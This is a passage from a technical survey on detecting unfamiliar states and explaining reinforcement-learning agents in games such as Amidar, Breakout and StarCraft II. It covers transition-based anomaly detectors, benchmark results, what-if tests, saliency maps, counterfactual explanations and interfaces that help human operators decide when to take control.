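An ensemble of value networks may give similar estimates for a state that looks normal even though the game has started to behave differently. For example, if an engine loses power, the spacecraft's position and speed may stay ordinary for a while. Transition-based detectors check for such changes by learning how the game should respond to each action. They need the result of a move, so their warning comes one step later than an ensemble's.

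The probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM), which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a standard detector of this kind. Several networks learn to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each one outputs a range of likely outcomes, from which the detector draws samples. The anomaly score is the squared distance from the actual next state to the closest sample:

$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\, \big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1} \big\rVert^2$$

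where $m$ is the network and $k$ is the sample. Taking the closest sample allows for games in which the same move can have different results. Suppose the samples say that a burst of the engine will slow the craft by 0.08, 0.09 or 0.11. If it slows by 0.10, the score is $0.01^2 = 0.0001$. If the engine is failing and the craft slows by only 0.02, the score is $0.06^2 = 0.0036$, which is 36 times higher.

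#### What the 2025 guarantee covers

*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector with a guaranteed detection rate. It uses five autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. Each learns to rebuild the next state, given the current one. The autoencoders do this well for common transitions between states and badly for rare ones, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar transition.

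To set the threshold, the agent plays another $M$ steps in the training environment, and the detector sorts the errors of all five networks from smallest to largest. The user chooses a tolerance $\delta$, and the threshold is the error at position $\delta \times 5M$ in the sorted list. During play, the detector raises an alarm if all five errors are at or above the threshold. Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the detector should catch 95% of unfamiliar transitions.

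With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the list has 5,000 errors and the threshold is the 250th smallest. About 95% of these errors, which come from ordinary play, are above the threshold, so even an ordinary transition has at least a 75% chance of exceeding it on all five networks. The detector would catch most unfamiliar transitions largely because it flags most transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-positive rate, and they use several networks partly to reduce it.

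The calibration also uses only transitions from the training environment, so it controls how often familiar transitions exceed the threshold. The guarantee extends to unfamiliar transitions only if their errors are at least as large. That is plausible, but autoencoders can sometimes reconstruct unfamiliar inputs well. Even if the assumption holds, each network may miss a different 5% of unfamiliar transitions, and a single miss prevents an alarm, so the guaranteed detection rate is 75%, not 95%.

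The detector ranked transitions fairly well. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random abnormal transition scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. When Prashant and colleagues changed the physics of LunarLander or perturbed the agent's actions, their detector scored 0.762 and PEDM scored 0.648. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the scores were 0.814 and 0.799. These results don't test the guarantee, because AUROC covers all possible thresholds.

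### OOD-RL-Bench: eight detectors and nine disturbances

Results from different studies are hard to compare because each uses its own disturbances. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, July 2026) puts eight detectors through the same tests. All the tests use one DQN agent that has mastered LunarLander. The game's state consists of eight numbers, which give the craft's position, velocity, tilt and rotation speed, and whether each leg is touching the ground. The agent can fire one of three engines or none.

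Mittag and colleagues fitted the detectors to 30 normal games and tested them on 20 disturbed games for each kind of disturbance. Games ran for up to 500 steps, and the disturbance began about a third of the way through. They calculated the AUROC by comparing each disturbed step with the same step of an undisturbed game from the same starting conditions. Otherwise, a detector whose score rises during every game could get a high AUROC without detecting the disturbance. The Lyapunov detector, which checks how quickly similar states drift apart, had an AUROC of 0.901 without this precaution and 0.539 with it.

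| Detector | What raises its score | Average AUROC | False-positive rate when it catches 95% | Average steps to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | A result far from every prediction | 0.874 | 37.8% | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over recent steps | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | A state in a region with little training data | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Networks that predict different next states | 0.720 | 64.2% | 131.6 |
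| Autoencoder | A state the network rebuilds badly | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | A state far from the training average, relative to normal variation | 0.649 | 74.3% | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar states that drift apart unusually fast | 0.539 | 74.2% | 261.6 |
| CUSUM | Deviations that add up over time | 0.495 | 80.6% | 145.5 |

PEDM had the best average AUROC but took the longest to raise an alarm. When a detector gave no alarm before the game ended, Mittag and colleagues recorded the maximum delay of 334 steps. PEDM's threshold was its highest score on a separate set of normal transitions, so one unusual transition could push the threshold above the scores of most disturbed steps. Most of the other detectors used a high percentile of normal scores instead. The false-positive rates in the table are based on a different threshold, low enough to catch 95% of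 disturbed steps, so PEDM's 37.8% false-positive rate and 271.9-step delay come from different settings.

The averages also hide large differences between disturbances. This table shows the detector with the highest AUROC for each one:

| Disturbance | Best detector | AUROC | Steps to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that randomly drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
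| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Readings that shift and vary more | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Readings that arrive several steps late | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Controls that stick on one action | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Exaggerated movement | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Exaggerated movement, only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
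| Exaggerated movement that builds up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

Late readings are hard to detect because each one is a normal state that only fails to match the agent's latest action. The main-engine fault does not affect most steps, and PEDM failed to give a timely alarm in any of the 20 games with this fault. To catch 95% of the disturbed steps in these two cases, PEDM would also have to flag 85% and 88% of normal steps, respectively.

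### How far the benchmark results carry

Tests of one agent in one simple game can show that a detector can fail, or that a better AUROC doesn't always come with a better alarm time, but they can't establish which detector is best in general. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a follow-up from November, tested 15 detectors in six environments with ten agents in each. Kernel density, which ranked third in the first study, ranked second to last. PEDM's score averaged 0.917 but ranged from 0.981 on a simulated humanoid robot to 0.805 on a miniature version of the Atari game Breakout.

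The follow-up study set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of normal scores, and PEDM's average delay was 12.5 steps. The environments and disturbances also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole improvement. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms, here on about 5% of normal steps. An alarm that went off at random on 5% of steps would take 20 steps on average to sound for the first time, only 7.5 steps longer than PEDM's average delay.

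The new detector in the follow-up compares how well one network predicts a transition forwards with how well another predicts it backwards. It had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, but a version with only the forward network did about as well and raised alarms sooner. The gains came largely from simpler choices, such as averaging the score over the last 20 steps. Under medium-strength disturbances, averaging raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and delayed the alarm by about four steps.

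These averages leave out the hardest cases. Only four of the nine disturbances met the study's conditions in all six environments, and those four did not include late readings or the action-dependent fault. Mittag and colleagues could test late readings on LunarLander and Breakout, where the new detector scored only about 0.68.

For Amidar, the choice of disturbances is a bigger limitation than the number of environments. Both studies mostly simulate faulty sensors and controls, or altered physics. Filling a segment before the game starts changes none of these. The player still moves left when the agent presses left and stays put when it walks into a wall, so a good transition model could predict every step correctly while the agent stands still and earns nothing. Mittag and colleagues recognise this gap and tried adding a measure of how unusual each state-action pair was. It didn't improve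 the average AUROC, but the disturbances in that average were not designed to lead the agent into unfamiliar states with normal physics.

### Most alarms may be false

Even a detector with a good AUROC can overwhelm an operator with false alarms when abnormal states are rare. If 2% of 1,000 steps are abnormal, a detector that catches 95% of them with PEDM's average false-positive rate of 37.8% would raise about 370 false alarms and 19 correct ones.

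| | Steps | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 20 | 95% | 19 |
| Normal | 980 | 37.8% | about 370 |

Of about 389 alarms, 19 are correct, or roughly one in 20. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1.9%. The new detector in the November study averaged 12.8% at the same detection rate, which would still produce about 125 false alarms.

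Results could be worse in real use, because both studies chose the 95% threshold after seeing the scores of the disturbed games. An operator has to set the threshold beforehand, without knowing what will go wrong. However, false alarms on neighbouring steps often belong to the same interruption, so the operator might be interrupted far fewer than 370 times. When the agent should hand over control after an alarm depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

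### Unfamiliar does not mean incompetent

A correct alarm means that the state or transition is unusual, but the agent may still handle it well, and the benchmark doesn't test whether it does. For five of the nine disturbances, Mittag and colleagues edited the recording after the game, so the agent had played normally. A detector still got full credit for flagging the edited steps.

In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) compared how well their detector spotted noise with how much the noise harmed the agent's performance. The detector uses only the average of each reading over the last ten states and how similar the latest reading is to those before it. In CartPole, they added noise to the agent's observations at three strengths, which reduced its reward by 1%, 25% and 50%. In one version of the test, the detector's AUROC was 0.90, 0.96 and 0.93 respectively. It was almost as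 good at spotting noise that hardly affected the agent as noise that halved its reward, so an operator could learn little from its alarm about how well the agent was playing. Charpentier and colleagues also found that, depending on how agents chose their actions, they could keep earning high rewards when the game's responses were perturbed.

An agent can also fail without triggering a detector. A likely example is the CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues, which ignored a moved coin. Running and jumping work as usual in such a level, so a transition-based detector would not flag it. If several value networks train on levels where the coin is always at the end, they can all learn to give that end a high value, and so still agree when the coin is moved. A detector that relies on the network's features may classify the level as familiar if those features ignore the coin. These are predictions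 from how the detectors work, and a detector that examines the whole picture might well detect the coin's new position. But its alarm would look the same as one for a harmless change of background. Someone would still have to move the coin and watch where the agent goes to find out what it is pursuing.

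## Testing the agent on altered versions of the current state

An operator who can copy the game can change something in the copy and let the agent play on, which is a more direct way to find the agent's weaknesses than waiting for an alarm. For example, if the operator moves the coin in a copy of a CoinRun level, an agent that has learned to head for the end of the level will run past the coin and earn nothing.

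These "what if" tests check how far the agent's success depends on details that could have been different, whereas simulated play in an unaltered copy predicts how the game will go if nothing unexpected happens. An Amidar agent that has memorised its route will do well in the unaltered copy, and also in the real game until something knocks it off the route.

### The Amidar test and the 75% rule

Druce and colleagues added what-if tests to their Amidar display because an observer could easily credit the agent with tactics it had never learned. The procedure has four steps:

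1. Copy the current state into a simulator.
2. Make one change that keeps the rules of the game: add a vertical line segment, fill a segment, or move the player to another legal position.
3. Let the agent play on from the altered copy and record its reward.
4. Mark the change green if the reward is above 75% of the agent's mean reward in unaltered games, and red if it is below.

The test never puts the player where an enemy would kill it immediately. The same program draws the boards in training and testing, so an incidental difference in the graphics can't cause a failure.

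Users could choose between three agents: one trained on the standard board, one on boards with extra vertical lines in random places, and one with random starting positions. A green mark for an added line is good evidence of generalisation for the first agent but not for the second, which trained on such boards. An operator who only wants to know whether the agent will cope can treat both marks the same way.

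The 75% cut-off is arbitrary. If an agent averages 80 points in unaltered games, the cut-off is 60, so a score of 61 is marked green, while scores of 59 and 0 are both marked red. The cut-off may also be too strict for changes that make the board harder for any player. Because each agent is compared with its own average, an agent that plays equally badly in every state can be marked green in all of them.

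The rule is harder to apply late in a game. Suppose the agent normally fills 80 of the 88 segments, at one point each, and has already filled 70 when the operator runs the test. If the test counts the reward for the whole game, the agent could stand still from then on and still get a green mark, because it would finish with 70 points, 88% of its average. If the test counts only the reward after the change, the agent can get at most 18 points from this board, so the mark would be red however well it played.

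A fairer test would have the agent play on from two copies of the same state, one altered and one not, and compare the points it earns in each. Showing the operator both scores as well as the colour would help. The comparison can still mislead near the end of a board. If the alteration fills one of the last three segments, it removes a third of the remaining points, so even an agent that plays perfectly would get a red mark.

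### Which changes to test

What-if tests need a simulator that lets researchers edit the game's state. Druce and colleagues used Toybox, which Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) built for this kind of experiment. It contains new versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a game at any point, export its state, edit it and resume play, which the standard Atari emulator did not allow. On a laptop, Toybox ran Amidar through the usual interface for agents at about 6,000 frames per second, roughly 100 times the speed of the original console, although the agent's network needs extra time to choose its moves.

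HackAtari has since made similar edits possible in the original games, with more than 224 variations across more than 33 games, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Few tasks outside games have a simulator that is both this easy to edit and this close to the real task.

Choosing a fair change also takes some knowledge of the game. Tosch and colleagues tested a Breakout agent with the ball launched at 72 different angles. The agent scored nothing when the ball started out horizontally, but no player could have scored, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounced from side to side forever. In Amidar, enemies follow a fixed timetable, so if a tester moves an enemy without changing its timetable, it jumps back to its scheduled place on the next step. To surround the player, a tester therefore has to change how the enemies move as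 well as where they are, and a failure could then be due to either change.

Moving the player has a similar problem, because it also changes the player's distance from every enemy and from the nearest unfilled segment. Researchers who study causes call this a "fat-hand" intervention because it changes more than intended. A red mark shows that the agent fails from the new position, but not which of these differences caused the failure.

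The operator also needs to know which changes could happen. Filled segments appear in every game of Amidar, and a person who takes over for a while may leave the player somewhere the agent would never have gone. But an extra line can appear only if someone changes the board. If nobody will, a red mark for that test is evidence of how the agent learned but gives no reason to distrust it in the current game.

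### Saliency maps and the stories they support

A red mark doesn't show the operator why the agent failed. A popular way to investigate is to use a saliency map, a heatmap laid over the screen that highlights the pixels that most influence the network's output. A common way to make one is to blur one small patch of the screen at a time, run the network again and measure how much its output changes.

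People can easily read explanations into the highlights on a saliency map. If an enemy is highlighted as it approaches, for example, the agent seems to be watching out for it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three had any further experimental support.

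Atrey and colleagues then used Toybox to test three such stories on agents trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method. The first was the well-known claim that Breakout agents learn to dig a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball can bounce around behind them. The saliency map did highlight the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the whole brick pattern sideways, the highlight weakened for shifts in one direction and strengthened for shifts in the other, so it depended on the tunnel's position as well as its presence.

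Tosch and colleagues tested the same claim through the agent's behaviour. They gave a PPO agent boards where one column had only one brick left, and measured how long it took to hit that brick. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have hit it quickly in most columns. This agent was very fast in one central column, fairly fast in a few places nearby, and about equally slow everywhere else. It sent the ball to the same predictable places whatever the board looked like. The agent may still have learned to use a tunnel in one familiar place, but these tests are evidence against a general skill of aiming at tunnels.

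The second story was about Amidar, where the maps often highlighted the score display as strongly as the player. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, saw the same pattern in a DQN agent and took it as a clear sign of memorisation. That would make sense, because the score, like the enemies' positions, shows how far the game has progressed. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways:

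- reset it to zero every few steps
- replaced it with random numbers every few steps
- froze it for the whole game
- started it at 3,000 and counted down

All four changes affected the agent's reward, usually because the agent died early, so it depended on the score display in some way. But the highlight on the score changed over time in almost the same way in every case. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in the highlight was only 0.04 to 0.27. The map gave reason to suspect that the score mattered, but the intervention was needed to measure how much.

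The third story was that the agent watches nearby enemies. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, the correlation was weak but in the expected direction for two of the five enemies, at about −0.3, and close to zero or in the opposite direction for the other three. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.07.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behavior but not for explaining it. This is partly because blurring a patch of the screen changes the picture without changing the game, and can produce a screen that the game would never show. Testing a claim about enemies or tunnels requires changing them in the game itself.

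### Showing a state in which the agent would act differently

Several newer methods build their explanations from changes to the game. They require different things and give the user different kinds of answer:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| What-if test | A state and a change to it | A green or red mark |
| Generated counterfactual state | A screen and an action the agent did not take | A similar screen on which it would take that action |
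| Reverse world model | A state and the action the user expected | A picture of how the game would have had to look |
| Play from more diverse states | The agent, a simulator and a way to reach new states | Videos of the agent playing on from those states |
| Causal model | Records of many games, described in terms people use | A sentence naming the factors behind an action |

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) presents the second method. It takes an action the agent didn't choose and looks for the smallest change to the screen that would make the agent choose it. In one Space Invaders example, the agent moves left and shoots, but would move right if a particular enemy were missing.

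The search runs on a compressed version of the agent's internal features. If $z$ represents the current screen and $a'$ is the alternative action, the aim is to find the $z'$ that minimises

$$\lVert z' - z \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{a}\, \pi(a \mid z') = a'$$

This gives the nearest point at which $a'$ becomes the agent's most probable action. Another network then generates a screen to match that point, keeping the parts of the original that don't affect the agent's choice and filling in the rest to suit the new action. The user sees both screens and a highlighted version of the difference between them.

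The drawings are fairly realistic but imperfect. Thirty people rated Space Invaders screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The drawings averaged 4.00 and real screens 4.97, while drawings from a stripped-down version of the method averaged 1.93. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappear. In Seaquest, a submarine game, one drawing contained two submarines, although the training screens never had more than one. A drawing also may not produce exactly the features that the search found, so it helps to feed the drawing back to the agent and check that the agent takes the new action.

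In a second study, 60 people tried to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The agents scored about equally well, but one could not see its own ship. Everyone watched a video of each agent and then looked at 20 explanations. For half the participants, the explanations were generated screens. For the other half, each explanation was the most similar real screen on which the agent had acted differently, picked from 25 million steps of play.

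| Explanation | Picked the faulty agent: after videos | Picked the faulty agent: after explanations | Named the fault after explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated screens | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Similar real screens | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The drop from 63% to 47% could be chance, but the real screens clearly didn't help. They often differed from the original in many ways at once, so people couldn't tell which difference mattered. The generated screens were less realistic but differed less from the original.

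The method was well suited to the fault in this study because the ship never moved in any of the faulty agent's generated screens, which gave people a consistent pattern to find. An agent that has memorised its moves may not show such a pattern.

Later work tries to improve the alternative states. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) compares its generated screens with those of Olson and colleagues, using agents that play Space Invaders and a game like Pac-Man. *RACCER* (2023) looks for alternative states that are reachable through play. People who saw GANterfactual-RL's screens predicted an agent's behaviour correctly about 71% of the time, and people who saw RACCER's states did better. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning have so far been used only in simplified environments such as gridworlds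 and Atari games.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, start from the action the user expected. Their agent learns a world model, a network that predicts what each action will lead to. They add a reverse world model, which predicts what came before and is trained on the same stored experience in reverse order.

Suppose a user expected a robot to turn left towards a stove, but it walked straight on. The forward model predicts the state after a left turn. From that state and action, the reverse model computes what the game would have looked like beforehand if the agent had chosen to turn left. The resulting picture might show the stove in a different place, where it always stood during training.

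Singh and colleagues tested this with 70 people and a simulated robot that made coffee from fictional recipes. In each of four scenarios, the researchers changed something in the robot's surroundings and the robot failed. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw a generated picture for each snapshot. Everyone then chose an object from one list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, so a random guess had a 6% chance of being right.

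| What had changed | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| An essential object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

People who saw the pictures took about as long as those who didn't, a little over three and a half minutes per scenario, and found the task less demanding. They also reported more satisfaction and more trust in the agent, though the extra trust may not be a benefit, since the agent had just failed four times.

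The researchers overfitted the agents to fixed layouts so that the agents would fail when something changed. The generated pictures may have helped just by reminding people of the training layout. A plain snapshot of that layout might have worked as well, but no group received one. The study also tested whether people could find the change, but not whether they could then get the robot working again. Singh and colleagues warn that the reverse model may predict poorly when the alternative state differs greatly from the states the agent usually met in training.

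### Showing how the agent plays elsewhere

An alternative screen explains one decision, but an operator may care more about what happens over the next few hundred steps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six studies that compare the agent's actual play with a sequence in which one or more actions differ. In one, the user proposes an action and the agent continues from the resulting state. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses language models to turn ordinary "what if" and "why not" questions into such comparisons. For example, a user can ask what would happen if a simple on-off controller replaced the agent, and the system writes the code for that controller and compares the outcomes.

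However, the user has to know what to ask. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that chooses the situations automatically. It pauses the agent at a random point in a game, lets a separate exploration policy take it somewhere it would not normally go, and then gives control back to the agent. The user watches videos of what the agent does next. The exploration policy uses only ordinary moves, so every situation can occur in play.

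The user study used an agent trained in a grid of four connected rooms. During training, the agent always started in the same room. It did well from there but usually failed from at least one of the others. Participants recruited online each watched ten videos of one kind: random games, games with "critical" moments when the agent strongly preferred one action, or play from the more diverse states. They then answered ten questions about the agent's play from other starting points.

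| Videos | Picked the agent's real behaviour from three options | Predicted whether it would succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Random games | 4% | 63% |
| Critical moments | 15% | 64% |
| More diverse states | 36% | 69% |

The new method did significantly better on the first task, but only because the other two did so badly. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time, so people who saw the diverse states did little better than chance. Each group also had only ten people. On the second task, the differences were not statistically significant.

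The scores of 4% and 15% came from participants who had watched the agent only in the part of the grid where it usually succeeds. One of the wrong options always showed a successful run, and these participants probably expected the agent to succeed everywhere. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants started with this expectation, so watching good play misled them.

The diverse states came from a hand-written exploration policy that could reach every part of a small grid. Such a policy would be hard to write for a complex game. The method also can't show states that no sequence of moves can reach. In Amidar, it could show the agent continuing from an unusual position, but not from an opening board with one segment already filled.

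### Naming the factors behind an action

The DARPA team behind the Amidar agents later built a system called CAMEL (Causal Model to Explain Learning), which explains an agent's choices in words. It first translates each StarCraft II state into facts a player would recognise, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the screen. From several hundred episodes, it learns how these facts relate to the agent's actions. To explain an action, it searches for changes to these facts that would have led the agent to act differently. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page from a collection of explainable AI tools, gives an example explanation: the AI would have moved to location A3 if there had been more than two enemies in the top half.

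The model was over 99% accurate on episodes held back from its training. This shows that it can predict what the agent does in ordinary play, but it is weaker evidence for a claim about what the agent would do in a situation that didn't occur. If two facts always change together in the records, the model could pick the wrong one as the cause. Someone can check this with a what-if test, by putting three enemies in the top half, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the agent moves to A3.

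Even with a correct model, choosing what to tell the user is still a problem, because many different changes could have led to another action. Druce and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle about flowers that died because nobody watered them. Either the gardener or the Queen of England could have saved them, but people blame only the gardener. Similarly, an agent might have acted differently with one more enemy nearby, or with slightly healthier marines and a slightly different layout. Druce and colleagues found no general way to rank these alternatives by how relevant a person would find them.

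### When there is no reason to find

All these explanations assume that the agent responds to the game in some consistent way, but Druce and colleagues found no consistent responses in their Amidar agent. They had wanted to say, for example, that it went north to reach an unfilled segment and would have gone elsewhere if that segment had been filled. They concluded that they could say nothing more meaningful about why the agent took an action in a given state than that it had learned to do so.

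This objection is serious because most explanation methods will produce an answer whether or not there is a reason to find. A generator can draw an alternative screen even for a memorised policy, and a causal model can name a factor that happened to vary with the agent's actions. Testers should therefore check that an explanation holds consistently across states before offering it. Suppose a tester finds 100 states in which the agent turned away from a nearby enemy, and removes the enemy from each. If the agent now goes straight on in 90 of them, it is fair to say that it was avoiding the enemy. If it goes straight on in 30, turns anyway in 40 and stops in 30, that explanation is wrong, even if some individual cases seem to support it.

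Lee shows how testing with an incompletely trained agent can hide the effect of something as simple as a wall. In one gridworld, a perfect agent could reach the goal from one of two positions, but the wall made the goal unreachable from the other. The trained agent failed from both, so anyone who compared its results would conclude that the wall made no difference.

Lee compares two policies instead of explaining one. The agent plays until it reaches a certain state, and then either continues or hands over to a baseline policy. Lee suggests showing users the states where this choice changes the total reward most. Lee demonstrated the method in a gridworld and in blackjack, which are small enough to calculate how often each policy visits each state. The comparison can identify a state where the agent does much worse than the baseline, even if nobody can explain the agent's behavior there.

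What-if tests measure results, so they can show where an agent works and where it doesn't even if its policy is memorised and it has no reasons for its actions. The Breakout agent of Tosch and colleagues coped with most launch angles, including some it may never have seen in training, but it sometimes got stuck hitting the ball straight up and down. An Amidar agent may play well on the standard board and fail as soon as a segment is filled in advance. Such descriptions cover only the changes someone has tested, but operators can act on them within those limits.

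## Showing the agent's reliability to the operator

To use a DNTS reading of 28, an operator needs to know that this agent's DNTS normally stays below 5 and what to do when it goes higher. Designers have tried to provide this context with graphs, colours, scores and written sentences, some of which can mislead an operator even when the measurement is correct.

### The Amidar interface

Druce and colleagues put six things on one screen for people watching their Amidar agents:

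1. A menu offers three agents, which differ in the boards they trained on.
2. A short note describes how the chosen agent trained. An agent called Alice, for example, trained on boards with extra vertical lines in random places.
3. A video shows the game in progress.
4. A graph plots the VEE on the vertical axis against the DNTS, tracing a path as the game goes on.
5. Written statements interpret the two measures.
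6. A what-if panel uses green and red borders to show how well the agent would play after a change to the board.

Each part of the interface helps users interpret the others. For example, users can see from the training note which green borders may only reflect practice. The path on the graph shows whether the agent is drifting away from familiar states, which a single reading can't show. Participants in the user study still had to learn the interface, and had about 15 minutes of training with many examples before they used it.

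The graph has a problem that a user would not notice. The VEE is the sum of the errors from the current step to the end of the game, so each step removes one error and adds none. In a game without chance, the point can therefore only move down or stay level unless someone interferes, even while the agent's play is getting worse. Plotting the average error over the remaining steps would avoid this.

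### An invented episode

This illustration uses the average error, and all its numbers and sentences are invented. The agent trained on the standard board. In its normal games, the DNTS stays below 5 and the average error stays below 1. Later points count in full. The operator twice takes the controls for a few seconds and then hands them back. From each moment in the table, a simulator plays the game to its end with no further interference.

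| Moment | DNTS | Average error | Sentence beside the graph | What the operator should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is on its usual route | 1 | 0.3 | "This position is familiar. The agent expects 30 more points, and the simulation agrees." | Let it play, but don't assume it could handle a changed board |
| The operator has moved the player to a neighbouring line | 9 | 0.8 | "This position is unusual. The agent expects 25 more points, and the simulation agrees." | Let it play and keep watching |
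| The operator has left the player in a far corner | 28 | 14 | "This position is very unusual. The agent expects 14 more points but earns none in simulation." | Take over |

The point starts at the bottom left of the graph, moves right, then jumps to the top right. Each sentence includes the expected points because a low error alone doesn't mean the agent is playing well.

Without a simulator, the operator would have only the DNTS and the agent's prediction at the third moment. A suitable message would be: "This position is very unusual. The agent predicts 14 more points, but this prediction is unconfirmed." The operator would still have good reason to take over, although the agent might have coped.

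### Reviewing StarCraft II after the game

Druce and colleagues ruled out showing explanations during StarCraft II games because they expected the agents to be too complex to explain in real time. The task was probably another obstacle. They had designed it to divide the player's attention, so anyone reading about the agent's marines would have had to neglect their own.

The researchers' first scenario was too complex to explain, even after the game. The agent had to be good at both overall strategy and controlling individual units. Participants had no background in AI and only about an hour with the explanations, which was too little time to cover everything such an agent might do.

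The interface is an after-action review, in which the user studies a recorded game. A grid of labelled squares overlays the replay, and a timeline below it shows every action the agent took. When the user selects an action, a panel lists the factors behind it and the replay highlights them. In one example, the agent attacked square B3 because of the number of enemies in the top half of the screen and the health of its marines. These explanations come from CAMEL, the causal model described earlier.

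The interface also has a "Confidence" plot, which shows how well the agent is predicting its own performance. This is close to what the VEE measures, and it is easier to obtain in a review, when the result of the game is already known. But the label is misleading, because an agent that correctly predicts it will lose every marine would show high confidence, which a user may take as a reason to hand over control. Druce and colleagues describe no counterpart to the DNTS, so the plot can't show whether a poor prediction came from an unfamiliar state.

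A review gives the user time to think, but it doesn't warn them during the next game. The user has to work out when the agent fails, remember it, and recognise the same conditions under pressure. Users can do this if the agent reliably fails in a few situations that can be described. It would be much harder with the Amidar agent, because its developers could find no rule for when it failed.

### Seven scores for the agent's designers

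In *IXDRL*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2023) present a toolkit that scores every step of a game from −1 to 1 on up to seven dimensions. They call the dimensions measures of "interestingness" because an unusual score might prompt a person to look more closely.

| Dimension | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Value | How highly the agent rates the current state, compared with other states in the recorded games |
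| Confidence | How strongly the policy favours some actions over others |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the value estimate is rising or falling |
| Incongruity | How far the latest reward and new value estimate depart from the previous estimate |
| Riskiness | How much the choice of action matters, judged by the gap between the best and worst actions or between the two most probable |
| Stochasticity | How much chance there is in the outcome |
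| Familiarity | How closely several learned models agree about the next state |

For an agent with a fixed set of actions, confidence is $1-2J$, where $J$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across the actions and runs from 0 to 1. With four actions, confidence is −1 if each has a probability of 25%, and about 0.76 if one has 97% and the others have 1% each.

Familiarity requires an ensemble of $K$ models that have learned to predict the next state from different samples of the agent's experience. If $d$ is the distance between two predictions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, then

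$$\text{familiarity}_t = 1 - \frac{2}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} d\big(\hat s^{(i)}_{t+1},\, \hat s^{(j)}_{t+1}\big)$$

With three models whose predictions are all 0.1 apart, familiarity is about 0.87. If they are 0.6 apart, it falls to 0.2.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the toolkit on the Atari game Breakout, a StarCraft II battle and a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper. They could compute familiarity only for Hopper, because its training algorithm already included a suitable ensemble. The other two agents would have needed a separately trained one. Hopper's familiarity averaged close to 1, but the test used its ordinary environment, so the result doesn't show whether the score would fall in an unfamiliar one.

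The names "confidence" and "incongruity" could mislead a non-expert. Hopper was the most successful of the three agents, yet its average confidence was −0.8. The StarCraft II agent's average was higher, at about 0, although it achieved its main objective in only 36% of 1,000 games. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but low confidence can be harmless. For example, Hopper's confidence in moving its foot joint was lowest in mid-air, when the foot has little effect. Incongruity is the one-step prediction error with the sign reversed, so it can stay near zero even when the value estimate is badly wrong.

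An expert can work around these problems by comparing scores with replays, which the toolkit can sort by any dimension. Sequeira and Gervasio also grouped 1,000 stretches of Breakout play by their average scores on the dimensions. One group of 451 averaged about 12 points in the game and another of 226 averaged 318, although the grouping didn't use game points. The researchers watched the videos to see what distinguished the groups. Such comparisons can help a designer decide what the agent should practise next. Although each analysis needs only data available up to the current step, an operator in the middle of a game would have little use for seven changing numbers.

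### From possible outcomes to a statement of confidence

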